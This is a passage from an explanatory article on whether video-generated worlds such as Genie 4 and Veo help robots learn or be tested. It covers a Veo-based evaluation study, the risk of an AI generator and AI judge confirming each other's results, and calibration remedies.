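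The researchers also trained agents to imitate recorded play, starting from different networks. Agents that started from Dreamer 4's world model did better than those that started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, and better than those trained from scratch. So learning to predict Minecraft footage taught the network something useful for playing, even without practice inside the world model.

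### Did generated worlds help Google's newest robots?

Neither SIMA 2 nor Dreamer 4 controlled a physical robot. Google's own robots are the obvious place to look for a benefit. Two weeks after releasing Genie 4, Google DeepMind announced a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind.

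According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 humanoid moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them. A second Gemini model tracked the overall job, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

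Google did not disclose the number of attempts, as 凤凰网 points out. If Apollo succeeded in 24 attempts out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the true rate is almost certainly above 94%.

The report doesn't mention generated worlds, so these results can't be counted as a success for Genie. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the July announcement of the previous model, doesn't mention them either. According to that post, the version of the model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Collecting that many on real hardware is manageable, which reduces the need for generated practice.

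In Google's demonstration with Spot and the pedal bin, simulated practice clearly carried over to a physical robot, but the practice took place in MuJoCo, a force simulator, rather than a video generator. Rao says part of it was balancing on three legs. Balance depends on weight and contact, which a force simulator computes and a video generator can only imitate.

Video generators can also help robots without simulating anything for them. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) adapted Nvidia's Cosmos video generator to output a robot's actions. The method's success supports the idea that a network learns something useful about movement from video. But the robot learned from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that practising in generated worlds helps.

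### Testing robots in generated video

The evidence is stronger for testing. In December 2025, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared generated tests with more than 1,600 real ones. They started with Google's Veo 2 video generator and trained it further on a large collection of robot recordings, so that it could show what would happen if a robot moved in a particular way. The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. One test runs like this:

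1. The policy receives an instruction, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and the opening image from each camera.
2. It chooses the arms' movements for roughly the next second.
3. The generator draws what all four cameras would see if the arms moved that way.
4. The policy receives the new images and chooses again, until eight seconds have passed.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

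The generator therefore responds to the arm positions the policy commands. If a policy reaches for the wrong place in the Veo simulator, the video should show the arm reaching there. In the checkers experiment, by contrast, Genie 4 was given captions describing what the robot was doing.

The team tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the simulator and on the robot. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or were in another language. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones but were always lower.

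Choromanski and colleagues used two measures that such a shift does not affect. One is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie on a straight upward line. The other is the *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how serious the ranking mistakes are. It takes the largest real difference in success rate between each policy and any other that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all the policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time and the simulator swaps the last two, the violations are 0, 0.05 and 0.05, which average 0.033. A simulator that reported half of every true success rate would score perfectly on both measures.

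The low predictions probably come from faults in the video. In one generated clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team also had trouble simulating contact, especially with small objects. A random fault is more likely to ruin a good attempt than to rescue a bad one, so faults should lower the predicted success rate.

The study supports using generated video to compare policies. It did not test whether robots can learn skills from generated video, because its policies had learned from people controlling real robots.

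The study also used Veo, not Genie. Its tests lasted eight seconds, and the team describes consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more as a future goal. No comparable test exists for Genie 4, which generates much longer scenes in which errors would have more time to appear.

### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Testing in a generated world is most useful for conditions that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to set up in the real one. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the opening picture in four ways. They added a coloured cloth to the background, a small soft toy or a large soft toy, or replaced the object the robot had to handle with an unfamiliar one. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects and ran the same policies on the robot.

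For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the soft toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials supported this prediction, with a rank violation of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. But there were only four conditions, and four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time, so the ranking of eight policies is better evidence.

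The videos also helped diagnose failures. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana instead because bananas were more familiar. An engineer who sees this knows to collect more examples of unfamiliar objects. A success rate alone would not reveal the cause.

The team also looked for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The team repeated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

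A simulator can help find dangers even if its predicted success rates are inaccurate. If it raises a false alarm, an engineer wastes an hour checking it. A missed danger is more serious, and confirming the dangers the simulator found doesn't show how many it missed. The physical tests used props, so nobody had to risk a hand injury.

Driverless cars have an even greater need to be tested in rare and dangerous situations. Waymo, which Google's parent owns, has built a driving simulator, the Waymo World Model (2026), on Genie 3. This is the most direct commercial use of Genie for testing an agent that works in the physical world. But the rarer an event is, the less real footage there is to check the simulation against. Waymo can compare a generated traffic jam with thousands of real ones, but it can't do the same for a tornado crossing a motorway. Waymo's decision to build on Genie shows that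 its engineers expect it to be useful, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real drives.

*World-in-World* (2025), a benchmark that judges world models by whether agents that use them complete their tasks, found that visual quality alone doesn't guarantee success. How accurately the video responds to the agent's actions matters more. For example, if a generated cup moves the same way no matter how hard a robot pushes it, the robot can't use the video to decide how hard to push, even if the cup looks realistic.

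### The self-confirming loop

Google's robotics demonstrations with Genie 4 have a weakness that the Veo study mostly avoids. Leiphone calls it a self-confirming loop. For the pipetting demonstration, it would work as follows:

1. A Gemini model writes a caption, such as "the robot dispenses the liquid into the well".
2. The generator draws frames that fit the caption, including liquid in the well.
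3. A Gemini model examines the frames, sees the liquid, and records a success.
4. The system uses the recorded success to train a robot.

Nothing checks whether the pipette was in a position to deliver the liquid. Leiphone compares this to a sport in which AI is both the athlete and the referee.

Google's instructions for a similar experiment show how easily a result can get into the text given to the video generator. Rao describes how Argon steered robot hands in the video model Gemini Omni to arrange five Scrabble tiles to spell "ARGON". The instructions tell Argon to state explicitly which areas become empty after an object moves. This is sensible, because the generator might otherwise leave a copy of the tile behind, but it also means that Argon supplies part of the outcome. If the text says that a space is now empty, the generator may draw it empty even if the hand never properly gripped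 the tile.

With the real robot arm in the mug demonstration, by contrast, Argon could not make a grasp succeed by describing a success. If the arm's software reported that a grasp had failed, Argon had to look again and recover.

The loop has two parts, generating the world and judging the results, and either can be biased without the other. When SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3, a Gemini model judged the results, but Google had reported that in earlier tests Genie 3 wasn't given the agent's goal. If the same was true in these experiments, only the judging was at risk of bias. In the Veo study, people judged the results, and the predicted success rates were too low. A generator that strongly favoured success would have made them too high.

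### A pipette that never misses

Invented numbers show why the loop is so harmful to training. Suppose a robot can lower a pipette directly over the well or slightly to one side, and that these are the success rates:

| Position of the pipette | Real success | Generated success |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the well | 90% | 90% |
| Offset from the well | 20% | 85% |
| Difference | 70 points | 5 points |

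A robot that learns by trial and error improves by noticing which actions work better, and the generated lab gives it almost nothing to notice. In reality, aligning the pipette raises the success rate by 70 points, which a handful of attempts at each position would make obvious. In the generated lab, it raises the rate by only 5 points, and the robot would need nearly 700 attempts at each position to detect that reliably.

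Training could even teach the robot to be careless. Suppose aligning the pipette takes extra time, and the training deducts 6 points for the delay. In the generated lab, careful alignment then earns 84 points and carelessness earns 85, so the robot chooses the careless approach. Its success rate falls from 85% in the generated lab to 20% in the real one.

An overall success rate can hide the problem. If a policy aligns the pipette nine times out of ten, its real success rate is

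0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

and its generated success rate is 89.5%. A gap of 6.5 points would look like the mark of a good simulator, even though the simulator gets the effect of misalignment almost completely wrong.

Testing also becomes less reliable. In reality, that careful policy succeeds 83% of the time, while a careless one that aligns the pipette only half the time succeeds 55% of the time. In the generated lab, the figures are 89.5% and 87.5%. The order is still right, but with 80 attempts each, chance would put the careless policy level or ahead in roughly a third of such comparisons. A simulator can therefore still be used to rank policies if it understates or overstates success across the board, but not if it mainly overstates how often an attempt succeeds after a mistake.

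A lenient judge can do similar damage even if the generator is accurate. Suppose that the judge recognises every success but also accepts a share f of the failures. Then

measured difference = (1 − f) × true difference

If the judge counts 80% of failures as successes, the two positions appear to succeed 98% and 84% of the time, and the difference shrinks from 70 percentage points to 14.

### Calibration, checkers and controlled changes

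The most dependable remedy is to run some of the tests in reality and use them to correct the rest. If the simulator is wrong by about the same amount everywhere, the correction is simple:

corrected rate = generated rate in new scenes + (real rate − generated rate in matched scenes)

Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time in 80 real scenes and 40% of the time in generated copies of them. If it then succeeds in 45% of a thousand new generated scenes, the best estimate of its success rate in real versions of those scenes is 65%, which is 45% plus the 20-point gap between the real scenes and their copies. The engineer gets information about a thousand new scenes but has to set up only 80 real ones.

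Subtracting 6.5 points from every generated pipette result would correct the average but leave the 5-point difference between the aligned and offset positions unchanged, so the engineer has to calibrate each kind of action separately. Ten real attempts at each position would give about nine successes with the pipette aligned and two with it offset, which is enough to show that the simulator understates the difference. But the real attempts must include mistakes, and engineers who mainly record robots doing a task properly won't have many examples of them.

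An independent checker can replace the lenient judge. In a real lab, a scale under the plate would detect whether liquid had arrived. A generated lab has nothing to weigh, so the checker needs a source of information other than the frames, such as a physics simulator that receives the same arm movements and calculates where the pipette tip ends up. Leiphone suggests letting the system mark a step as unconfirmed when the evidence is insufficient. For training, an unconfirmed result is better than a false success because engineers can leave the attempt out.

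Engineers can also test the simulator directly by keeping the starting image, text and random seed the same and varying only where the pipette moves. On a standard 96-well plate, neighbouring wells are 9 millimetres apart, so an offset of 4.5 millimetres puts the tip midway between two wells. A useful simulator should show success falling as the offset grows. If success stays at 85% all the way to the midpoint, the robot can't learn to aim in that simulator.

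In the opposite test, the engineers would keep the movement the same and change the caption from "dispenses the liquid into the well" to "misses the well". If the result changes with the caption and not with the pipette's position, the generator is depicting what the caption says.

The Veo simulator suits the first of these tests because it takes the robot's positions as input. Genie 4 suits it less well in the form Google has demonstrated for robots, where captions direct the movement. A caption such as "move the pipette slightly to the left" is too imprecise to teach a robot the difference between one millimetre and four.
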